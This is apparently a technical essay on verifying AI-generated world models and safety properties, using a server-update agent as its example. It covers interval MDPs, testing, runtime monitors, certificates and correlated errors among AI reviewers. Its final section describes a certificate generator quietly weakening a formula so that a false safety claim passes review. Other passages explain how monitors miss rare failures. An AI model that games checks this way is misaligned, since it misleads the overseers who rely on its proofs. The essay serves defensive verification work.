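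A planning program ran a simulated coffee shop for 50 days to test whether the graph mattered, using either the full model or versions with a worse graph or none. All versions predicted individual quantities about equally well. Yet the shop ended with an average budget of 9,951 under the full model, 4,853 under a version that treated the random quantities as independent, and less than 1,700 under the other two. In a harder theme-park simulator, the business survived all 50 days in 95 per cent of runs with the full model and in 8 to 47 per cent with the alternatives. A model with a low average prediction error can therefore still lead to poor decisions because it misses how the quantities vary together.

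The same mistake could affect the update agent. Suppose the network is bad on half of all days. On those days, a fast install degrades the server with probability 0.18, and continuing from the degraded state causes an outage with probability 0.35. On good days, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05. If engineers test each step separately on randomly chosen days, they will get averages of 0.10 and 0.20, as in the table, and calculate a worst-case outage probability of 0.02. But bad installs and bad continuations tend to fall on the same days, so the true probability of an outage from installing fast and then continuing is 0.032. The model's state therefore needs to include the state of the network.

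Uncertainty about a single number is easier to handle, because Storm also accepts interval MDPs, which give transitions a range of probabilities. Volk and colleagues did this with their dice. If "fast" degrades the server with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and "continue" then causes an outage with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25, the worst-case probability of both happening is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03. A generator that cannot justify an exact figure should write a range and give the source of each bound.

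### Signs of a bad model

Several symptoms of a bad model are cheap to test for before anyone spends time on a proof:

- States or actions that the model never reaches. In the direct model of Etcd Raft, TLC could run only a quarter of the actions. If the harmful state is unreachable, every limit on its probability will hold.
- Deadlocks, which are states with no next step. If a language model forgot both commands for the degraded state, PRISM would by default add a loop there and print a warning. The server would stay degraded forever, and the probability of an outage would be 0.
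- Properties that hold for trivial reasons. Across the three leading language models, Bisharat and colleagues counted 30 correct results. In nine of them the model never left its initial state, and in another nine the property tested only that variables held the right kind of value. Without these 18, the share of correct models falls from 10 to 4 per cent.
- Suspicious simplicity. A DeepSeek-R1 model of another Raft system scored 100 per cent on execution because it left out most of the protocol, and its conformance was 0.

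Bisharat and colleagues also replaced each invariant with the constant TRUE, and counted a result as meaningful only if TLC then reported a failure. Five of the 30 met this standard, but the number is hard to interpret, since a model that satisfies a real invariant should also satisfy TRUE. Keeping the property and damaging the model is more informative. For example, if the model is changed so that "continue" always causes an outage, the worst case for the update agent should rise from 0.02 to 0.10. If the result doesn't change, the property is disconnected from the model.

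### A crash that nobody mentioned

A model can pass all these tests and still lack an important failure. Suppose that the operator of the update agent writes this prompt and attaches the measured frequencies:

> An agent installs updates on a server. A fast install usually works but sometimes leaves the server degraded. A careful install takes longer and rarely degrades it. If the server is degraded, the agent can repair it or continue with the update, and either may cause an outage.

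A faithful translation is the model with four states and four actions used so far. In that model a server can go down only after it has been degraded, because the prompt mentions no other way. Now suppose that one fast install in a hundred crashes a working server outright:

| | done | degraded | outage | Worst-case probability of an outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "fast" in the generated model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
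| "fast" on the real server | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The real server breaks the limit of 0.02, but the generated model parses, reaches all its states, has no deadlocks and responds to deliberate damage. A correct checker will also accept a certificate that the model meets the limit.

Asking the language model for failures that the description omits may help, since its training data includes many accounts of servers that crashed during updates. A reviewer can also check the transitions that have probability zero in the environment model. The two actions in working and the two in degraded could each lead to any of four states, which makes 16 possible transitions, and seven of these have probability zero. Only two of the seven, a crash during a fast install and a crash during a careful one, lead to an outage. An engineer could say in a minute whether either can happen. In a larger model,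 the reviewer could start with the zero-probability transitions into harmful states and ask for evidence that each is impossible. Trace validation would also expose the missing crash, but only if the logs cover enough installs to include one.

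## Testing a generated model against the real system

How many installs are enough depends on how rare the crash is. Suppose that "fast" crashes a working server in 0.5 per cent of runs, that the table wrongly counts these runs as done, and that everything else in it is right. The true worst case is then 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.025, not 0.02. If a tester runs "fast" N times, the probability of seeing no crash is (1 − 0.005)ᴺ, which is still 0.37 for 200 runs. Rarer crashes need far more runs:

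| True probability of a crash | No crash in 200 runs | No crash in 1,000 runs | No crash in 10,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 0.37 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A clean test record therefore supports only an upper limit on the probability of a crash. After N runs without a crash, that probability is below about 4.6/N with 99 per cent confidence, because a higher one would produce a crash in at least 99 per cent of N-run tests. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.0046, and a model that allows for a crash with that probability has a worst case of about 0.025. Getting the limit below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 clean runs. If the operator requires a worst case of at most 0.02, no number of clean runs is enough, because the model's worst case is already 0.02 before allowing for a crash.

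### A game model that passed its tests and lost

A model's error in a rare situation does more harm if somebody seeks that situation out. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured this with board games, whose true rules are available for comparison. Language models from the GPT-5.4 family read a game's rules and wrote a simulator in Python. A planning program then chose its moves by simulating possible continuations. The pipeline accepted a simulator only if it correctly predicted every transition in about 40 games of random play.

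The main experiment used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the other's general. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. The rules given to the language model did not mention this tie-break. It decided only 2.5 per cent of random games, because most of them end much earlier, but 28 to 43 per cent of games between planners reached the move limit, depending on the measurement.

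Each player in this table faced a planner that used the true rules. A draw counts as half a win.

| Model used by the player | Games | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rules | 2,400 | 0.495 |
| Handwritten, without the tie-break | 2,400 | 0.404 |
| Generated from the incomplete rules | 1,080 | 0.345 |
| Generated from the complete rules | 2,400 | 0.471 |

The handwritten model differs from the true game only in the tie-break, so the gap between 0.495 and 0.404 measures the effect of that one rule. The 95 per cent intervals around the two figures do not overlap. The generated simulators did even worse, probably because they had other small flaws. Nine of the 20 simulators generated from the incomplete rules passed the test with 100 per cent accuracy, and in all nine cases the sample happened to contain no game that the tie-break decided. A higher pass mark would not have helped, because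 accuracy was also above 98 per cent on the states that the planner itself visited, and the few wrong states were the ones that decided games.

Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

where the play cost is the drop in win rate from using a model without the rule, the rarity is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of test games. With a play cost of 0.091, a rarity of 0.0253 and 40 test games, the tests miss the rule with probability 0.36 and the expected harm is 0.033. With 200 test games it falls to 0.0005. The second factor is exact if the test games are independent, and it is the same calculation as for the crashing server. The first has to come from measurement.

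The harm to play stays roughly constant however rarely the rule comes up in random play. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44 to 7 per cent, while the share of skilled games showed no clear trend. For an ordinary server, however, the harm shrinks as the failure gets rarer. A crash with probability r adds about r to the probability of an outage, so the expected harm from missing it in N tests is about r(1 − r)ᴺ, which is never more than 0.0004 for 1,000 tests. This limit doesn't hold if an attacker controls the agent and knows how to trigger the crash. Nobody can use the formula to estimate the harm from an unforeseen failure either, because its probability is unknown.

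Showing the language model more games did not restore the missing tie-break rule. In one attempt, it received 54 real transitions that depended on the rule and had 12 rounds to correct its code, but the code still lacked the rule. Invented positions gave worse results. Given 120 of them, the larger of two language models wrote a simulator that got 0.4 per cent of transitions right. In a trial with up to 200 games in each sample, all 120 simulators lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then discovered that his software had been cutting off the error messages before they showed the expected results. After he fixed this, all 12 simulators in a further test still lacked the rule, although nine had almost everything else right. When the written rules included the tie-break, the language model coded it correctly at the first attempt.

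He describes this as translating rules instead of inferring them. The written rules may have taken precedence over the data. In one of two trials, Claude Sonnet noticed the positions that didn't fit and concluded that scoring them as draws already matched the specification. He allows that stronger models, or agents with better tools, may infer such rules. Until someone demonstrates that, a failed test should go both to the generator and to a person who can correct the description.

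The experiments show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Aguilar Martín designed the tie-break to be rare in random play but important in skilled play, after six other candidate rules had failed to be both. In small games with complete rules, simulators that passed the test were also accurate in the planner's games. Games are also easier to test than servers because their rules are exact. One wrong prediction proves a game simulator wrong, whereas one degraded server is compatible with almost any value in the "fast" row.

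### Interval estimates

The probabilities that the table does contain are estimates too, and a careful model gives each one a range. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to set the width. If testers try an action N times in a given state, the true probability of an outcome lies within

√( ln(2/γ) / 2N )

of the observed frequency, except with probability γ. For 10,000 trials and γ = 0.01, this half-width is 0.016. Suppose that "fast" and "continue" have had 10,000 trials each, with observed frequencies of 0.10 for degrading and 0.20 for an outage. The upper limits are then 0.116 and 0.216, and the worst case rises from 0.02 to 0.116 × 0.216, or about 0.025.

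Each of these intervals may fail with probability 0.01, so the chance that at least one fails is larger. To have 99 per cent confidence in all nine of the table's transitions together, one can divide the permitted error probability by nine. With 10,000 trials of every action, this increases the half-width to 0.019 and the bound to 0.026. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) recommends the Wilson score interval, which is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1 and lowers the bound by more than this correction raises it. With 99 per cent confidence for each interval, it gives a bound of 0.023 from the same data.

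Model checkers handle such ranges with robust MDPs, in which each action has a set of possible probabilities and the calculation assumes the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. Interval MDPs are the easiest kind to solve. For each action, the algorithm sets each outcome's probability to its lower limit, then raises the worst outcome's probability to its upper limit, then the next worst's, stopping when the total reaches 1. For "fast", done starts at 0.884 and degraded at 0.084, and degraded receives the remaining 0.032.

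The worst case is the same whether the probabilities are fixed or vary within their intervals during a run. The bound of 0.025 therefore also holds for a server whose failure rates drift, as long as they stay within those intervals.

But it holds only if no transition is missing from the list. Suilen and colleagues define an interval MDP so that each transition either has a lower limit above zero or does not exist. They explain that this restriction keeps the calculations tractable, and that some statistical methods avoid it. With this restriction, more data can narrow the intervals of the listed transitions but cannot add a new one. Suppose the installer writes its own log and a crash destroys the entry for that install. The log may then contain 10,000 fast installs and no crashes, even if one install in a hundred crashes the server. The true worst case would be 0.03, above the bound of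 0.025.

Engineers can avoid this by listing every conceivable transition into a harmful state, including those that no test has produced. How much this raises the worst case depends on the formula used to bound each transition's probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives a crash that was never observed a range of 0 to 0.016, which raises the worst case from 0.025 to 0.038. The Wilson interval has an upper bound of 0.0007, and the worst case stays at about 0.023. So there is little reason to leave out such a transition, as long as the tests could have recorded it.

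The intervals also assume that each trial of an action is an independent draw with the same probability. If the network is bad on half of all days, as in the earlier example, installing fast and then continuing causes an outage with probability 0.032, although the separate frequencies are exactly 0.10 for degrading and 0.20 for an outage, which multiply to 0.02. Pooling more data from good and bad days doesn't correct this, because narrower intervals only bring the bound closer to 0.02. Ranges that cover both kinds of day, 0.02 to 0.18 for degrading and 0.05 to 0.35 for an outage, give an upper bound of 0.063, which is the true probability on a bad day.

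Separate intervals can be needlessly pessimistic when several rows depend on one unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of a type of disk, because they allow that rate to be low in one row and high in another. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) keeps such dependencies in the model and gets substantially tighter estimates. The full problem is very hard to solve, so the method replaces it with simpler problems. Their bounds are still sound because they allow more possibilities than the original.

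### Policies that reach untested states

Test data also depend on the policy that produced them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of statistical guarantees for learned policies, notes that in sequential decision-making, unlike in learning from labelled examples, the agent's actions influence the data it observes, and the distribution over states shifts when the policy changes.

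Suppose engineers test the update agent with the cautious policy, "careful" and "repair". In 1,000 runs the server is degraded only about 20 times, and the engineers never test "continue". If the deployed agent chooses "fast" and "continue", it will meet a degraded server in 10 per cent of its runs and take an action they have no data on. Collecting 10,000 trials of "continue" by running "fast" would take about 100,000 installs. Putting a test server into the degraded state on purpose would take much less work.

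When nobody has tried an action in some state, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* gives each listed outcome a probability range from just above 0 to 1. If the outcomes of "continue" have this range and the rest of the table is exact, the worst case is 0.10. This bound is sound, though an operator will find it unsatisfactory, and it shows which action to test next.

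A planner can make the problem worse because it searches for actions that look good in the model. If the table understates the danger of "continue", the planner's policy will tend to choose "continue" more often. Engineers should therefore include runs of the policy they will deploy in their tests, and repeat those runs when the policy changes. For a bound that covers every policy, they need data on every action in every state.

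A few well-chosen test runs can reveal errors that thousands of random ones miss. Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon in which each player must make eight correct moves in a row to survive, and then guess a hidden fact about the opponent. Skilled players always reach the guess, but two random players do so in only one game in 65,536. He wrote a model that was wrong only about the final guess. It passed all 8,156 checks in a test of 2,000 random games, but a player using it then lost every game against a player using the correct model. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between skilled players, the model failed the test with four errors.

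That extra game came from planners that used the true rules, so the faulty model did not influence which situations the test covered. The test games should also be new. If a generator has revised its model to fit a set of runs, passing those runs again is weak evidence, and the limit of 4.6/N no longer applies. Aguilar Martín proves a version of this limit for models that were complete before the test sample was drawn. For a program generated with access to the sample, his bound requires more test games than the program has bits, or about ten thousand for a program of about one kilobyte.

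### Monitoring the model during use

Once the system is running, every step tests the model again. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses the model to predict the next state, then scores the prediction against the real one. One of the scores it uses is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. The monitor reports a running average of the scores, with an interval that, with high probability, contains the true value throughout the run. Each monitoring step takes about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible next states.

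The monitor was tested on eight standard models whose probabilities had been deliberately corrupted. When the corruption was severe, making rare transitions common and common ones rare, the monitor took about 30 to 50 observations to detect it by comparison with the true model. With milder random noise, it took 70 to 105 observations for five of the models and reached no verdict after 1,000 for the other three.

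Average scores are poor at revealing rare failures. For the "fast" row, the Brier score is 0.02 if the install succeeds, 1.62 if it degrades the server and 1.82 if it crashes it. The average is 0.180 if the table is right and 0.189 if one install in 200 crashes the server. Telling these averages apart takes roughly 20,000 installs, by which time about 100 servers have crashed. A much simpler monitor that raises an alarm at any transition the table rules out would react to the first crash.

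Some unexpected transitions are more serious than others. Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which the model contains a group of safe states with no transitions out. The real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One stays inside the safe group and doesn't affect safety, while the other leaves the group and leads towards an unsafe state. The probability of staying safe is 0.9 in the model and 0 in the real system. A version of the monitor that gives more weight to transitions out of the safe group detected the mismatch earlier.

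### Betting against a certificate

A monitor can also check the certificate instead of the whole model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for functions of the state whose expected value must not rise, or must fall by some minimum, as the system runs. For the update agent, one such function gives each state its worst-case probability of an outage: 0.02 for working, 0.20 for degraded, 0 for done and 1 for outage. If the table is right, no action raises the function's expected value.

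A single rise proves nothing, since a correct table also allows some installs to degrade the server. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by betting imaginary money:

1. It starts with one unit and, before each step, stakes a fraction of what it has on a rise.
2. After the step, it divides the change in value by the largest possible fall. For "fast", this gives a score of −1 for done, +9 for degraded and +49 for a crash.
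3. It multiplies its money by 1 + stake × score. With a stake of 0.02, a successful install multiplies the money by 0.98, a degraded server by 1.18 and a crash by 1.98.
4. It raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units.

If the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the money on average, so the probability that a starting stake of 1 unit ever grows to 20 is at most 1/20, however long the system runs. Raising the alarm threshold from 20 units to 100 would reduce the probability of a false alarm to at most 1/100 but delay real alarms.

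Suppose that "fast" starts to degrade the server in 30 per cent of runs instead of 10. With the best constant stake, the alarm comes after about 20 installs. By then about six installs will have degraded a server, and if the agent repairs those servers, there will probably have been no outage. If one install in 200 crashes the server, the alarm comes after about 1,600 installs, about eight of which will have caused a crash. The real monitor is slower because it has to estimate a good stake from past observations.

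Giacobbe and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. One weights all recent observations equally, one favours the latest, and one favours observations from similar states. They changed several simulated systems so that the certificates no longer held and ran each system 50 times. The table gives the best of the three results.

| Change to the system | Runs with an alarm, out of 50 | Median delay in observations |
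| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | no alarm |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Controller weakened by 5% | 19 | fewer than half raised an alarm |
| Controller weakened by 20% | 50 | 1,349 |

For the building and the tanks, only the monitor that favoured similar states raised an alarm, because the condition failed in some states while holding on average. In other tests that monitor did worse than the alternatives, and no single setting was best everywhere. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. Under the paper's bound on detection delay, halving the size of a violation roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it.

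### Looking ahead and falling back

Some monitors try to give a warning before anything goes wrong. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a barrier function, represented by a neural network, while the system runs. At each step, it calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time, and verifies the barrier function only in the relevant part of that region. The test simulated one satellite approaching another. Checking one of the larger networks over all states had not finished after two hours, while the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions.

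For that network, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It calculates the reachable region from a model of the satellite, so if the real satellite can do something the model excludes, the region is too small and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. A common design, the Simplex architecture, pairs the main controller with a verified backup that can override it. For the update agent, the backup could be the policy that always chooses "careful" and "repair". Giacobbe and colleagues leave how to respond to their alarms for future work.

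The backup's safety depends on the state in which it takes over. The cautious policy leads to an outage with probability 0.001 from a working server, but with probability 0.051 from a degraded one, because the first repair can already fail. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu likewise acknowledge that the backup may not react in time if the system is already near the edge of the certified region. The alarm must therefore come early enough for the backup to act, but a margin large enough for that will also cause more unnecessary interventions.

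If the alarm means that the environment model is wrong, the backup may be unsafe too, since engineers may have used the same model to verify it. A bad disk that makes "fast" dangerous could also make "repair" dangerous. The backup needs separate evidence that it is safe, or should be so simple that it depends on very little of the model. For example, the update agent could stop installing updates on working servers and call an engineer, although this leaves known security flaws in place for longer.

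Monitoring works best for errors that first show up in harmless ways, such as a rising share of degraded servers. A direct crash gives no warning before the outage. If the same agent looks after a thousand servers, the operator can still use that outage to protect the others, provided that the monitor pools their data and the operator can halt all of them. Where even one failure is unacceptable, as with an update that erases the only copy of a database, the operator needs evidence that the failure is impossible or sufficiently rare before switching the agent on.

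## Writing the safety property and having it reviewed

A requirement that outages be "sufficiently rare" has to be written as a formula before a program can check it. Suppose the operator of the update agent sets the limit at 1 per cent. It is still unclear whether the limit must hold whatever the agent does or only for a careful agent, whether it covers servers that are already degraded, and whether it applies to each update or to a whole year.

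### One request, several formulas

The probability of an outage in the update model depends on the policy and the starting state:

| | From working | From degraded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest over all policies | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Lowest over all policies | 0.001 | 0.051 |

Only one of these four numbers is within the limit of 0.01. If every policy must respect the limit from the initial state, the formula is

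```
P<=0.01 [ F "outage" ]
```

This is false, because choosing "fast" and "continue" gives 0.02. If it is enough that some policy respects the limit, the formula is

```
!(P>0.01 [ F "outage" ])
```

The part in parentheses means that the probability exceeds 0.01 under every policy, and the exclamation mark negates it. The formula is true because the probability is only 0.001 under the cautious policy.

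Both are fair translations of "the agent can install updates with at most a 1 per cent chance of an outage". Someone designing an agent may want the weaker version, which shows that a safe enough design exists. An operator who doesn't know how the agent will behave needs the stronger one.

To include degraded servers, one can write `filter(forall, P<=0.01 [ F "outage" ], s<2)`, which checks the formula in the working and degraded states. The condition `s<2` is easy to forget, but without it the check includes the outage state, where the probability is 1, so the property could never hold.

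A yearly limit is much stricter. With 52 updates a year, each starting from a working server, the probability of at least one outage is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 0.65, under the worst policy and about 0.05 under the best. To stay within 1 per cent a year, even an agent following the best policy could install only ten updates. Checking a yearly limit also requires a larger model, because the present one ends after a single update.

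An operator who sees these readings side by side can choose between them in a few minutes. If the generator picks one without telling the operator, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

### How well language models write properties

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user wants into properties that a program can check. He argues that the main difficulty is validating these properties, since only the user can say whether they are right. In his example, a user asks to remove duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want to keep one 2 (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove both (1, 3, 4). A language model's output will follow whichever reading its training data makes more likely.

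AI-written properties can still be useful. Lahiri describes a test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. Language models wrote conditions that each function's output should meet, and these conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, measured accuracy more directly. They had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, into linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). They then judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. Newer models would probably do better.

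The length of a requirement was a poor guide to its difficulty. The models got one with many separate conditions right 87 per cent of the time, but got a short one that allowed manual override except in two special situations right only 17 per cent of the time. They typically wrote that if neither situation applies, override is permitted. This formula doesn't enforce the exceptions, because a system that always permits override satisfies it.

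The same slip could occur in a formula for the update agent. Suppose the agent may choose "continue" only if a backup exists. The right formula is `G (continue -> backup)`, meaning that whenever the agent continues, there is a backup. The reversed formula, `G (backup -> continue)`, is true of an agent that always continues, with or without a backup. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated. These errors are the most dangerous for safety because the check can pass despite the violation. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement.

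Linear temporal logic can't express probabilities, so these results don't show how often a language model would interpret "at most 1 per cent" correctly.

More attempts help, but only if someone can recognise the correct translation. Each model translated at least 87 per cent of the requirements correctly within five attempts, but Newcomb and Ochoa point out that picking the correct formula from several plausible ones takes some knowledge of temporal logic. *Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey of 94 papers, describes a system in which human feedback through interactive prompting also raised accuracy in an unfamiliar domain from 27 to 78 per cent.

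### Testing the property before proving it

Simple tests can expose some bad properties. Suppose the operator has disabled "continue". The rule that the agent continues only with a backup then holds only because the agent never continues. Verification researchers call such a result vacuous, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) is one of many papers on the problem. The basic test is to replace part of the formula with something that makes it harder to satisfy. Replacing "backup" with "false" gives `G (continue -> false)`, which means that the agent never continues. If this also holds, the original result did not depend on backups.

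To check whether a limit on a probability holds vacuously, one can lower the limit to zero. If `P<=0 [ F "outage" ]` holds, the model cannot reach an outage. A vacuous result may be harmless, as it is while "continue" stays disabled, but somebody should know about it before enabling "continue" again.

Damaging the model on purpose, the test suggested earlier for generated models, also shows which kinds of harm a property overlooks. The table compares the limit on outages with a formula that requires every policy to finish the update with probability at least 0.98:

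| Change to the model | `P<=0.02 [ F "outage" ]` | `P>=0.98 [ F "done" ]` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | holds (0.02) | holds (0.98) |
| "continue" always causes an outage | fails (0.10) | fails (0.90) |
| "fast" crashes one working server in 100 | fails (0.03) | fails (0.97) |
| degraded servers stay degraded forever | holds (0) | fails (0.90) |
| no action has any effect on a working server | holds (0) | fails (0) |

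The limit on outages holds in two damaged models, one in which a tenth of fast installs permanently ruin the server's performance and one in which the agent never installs anything. In the undamaged model, every run ends in done or outage, so the two formulas are equivalent and the difference between them appears only in the damaged models.

Lahiri describes a similar test for properties of ordinary functions, using example inputs with their correct outputs. The property should accept every correct output and reject most altered versions of those outputs. (He calls these requirements soundness and completeness, so "sound" here means something different from "sound" in "sound abstraction".) One property he describes was for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it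 as strong, but the test showed that an empty result always satisfies it. The property also needed to require that every common element appear in the result.

These tests cover only the kinds of damage somebody thought of. Lahiri notes that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, which is hard to ensure.

### Showing the property to a person

People find concrete cases easier to judge than formulas. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. For a function that finds the elements two lists share, the user might reject the output [2, 2] for the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], establishing that the result should have no repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers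 correctly evaluated 84 per cent of AI-written code with the tool, compared with 40 per cent without it.

The same idea works for choosing between formulas, but a limit on a probability needs a different kind of example. A single run that ends in an outage doesn't show which formula is right, since almost any limit allows an occasional outage. A better question for the operator is whether it's acceptable that a careful agent would bring down one server in 1,000 but a careless one could bring down one in 50. If the answer is no, the property must cover every policy.

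Another option is to translate the formula back into plain language. Newcomb and Ochoa had each language model explain how the parts of its formula matched the requirement, and found the explanations helpful for difficult cases. But if a model reversed an implication, its explanation may match the requirement even though its formula doesn't. It is safer to have the formula translated by a person or another language model that hasn't seen the requirement, and then compare the translation with the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend a program called ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline. It uses only the formula, so it can't repeat the first model's misreading of the requirement.

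### One misunderstanding in two places

All these checks get weaker if the same AI writes the model and the property. Suppose one fast install in 50 leaves the server running but prevents anyone from logging in. The operator would call that an outage. An AI that takes "outage" to mean the machine is off will count these installs as done in the model, and will also define the label "outage" to exclude them. Because the two mistakes are consistent with each other, nothing looks wrong when the model checker reports a worst case of 0.02, although the operator's users face one of 0.04.

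If somebody else had written the property from the users' point of view, it would have mentioned logins. The model has no state for a server that runs but rejects logins, so someone would have questioned the mismatch. A second author gives less protection the more often two authors make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with human programmers. Engineers had proposed running several independently written programs side by side and taking a majority vote of their outputs, on the assumption that the programs would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

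Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at both universities made these shared faults. Several students, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

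Advocates of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification and 48 programs that coding agents from several companies wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

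Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed on 419. Voting corrects a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

### What a second AI reviewer adds

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a language model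 used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept one is

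p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Applied to reviewers of safety properties, it gives these figures:

| Reviewers | Wrong properties that both accept |
| --- | --- |
| Each misses 20%, independent errors | 4.0% |
| Each misses 20%, correlation 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Each misses 20%, correlation 0.26 | 8.2% |
| One misses 20% and the other 10%, correlation 0.36 | 6.3% |

The paper's experiments applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to only 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly. A more accurate reviewer is therefore usually more useful than one from a different company.

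Adding many reviewers has limited value too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of the items. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for code in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that possible gain.

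Agreement between AI reviewers is thus weak evidence that a property is right, though it is worth investigating where they differ. A second author is most useful for writing another property from the original request, without seeing the first author's version. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that did this with two formal specifications and used mathematical methods to find inconsistencies before anyone wrote the software. For the update agent, one author might write the limit on outages and another the requirement to finish the update. Checking both properties against the damaged models would show where they differ, and the operator could then decide whether a permanently degraded server is acceptable.

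A reviewer can also catch contradictions without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. One could likewise ask AI reviewers, in separate questions, whether the property allows a server that rejects logins and whether it forbids one. The test misses reviewers who are consistently wrong. After correction for a tendency to say yes, it caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

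A second author can't add a fact to the safety property if neither author knows it. For example, if the request never mentions logins, two language models from different companies may both leave them out, while someone on the help desk would think of them immediately. Getting new information about the system adds more independence than having another model read the same text.

### Fixing the statement before the search for a proof

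A generator trained to get certificates accepted may weaken the property, just as it may write an optimistic model. Suppose its task is to prove `P<=0.01 [ F "outage" ]`, which is false in the update model. If it changes `F` to `F<=1`, the formula covers only outages within one step. A working server cannot reach an outage in one step, so the new formula is true, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the change.

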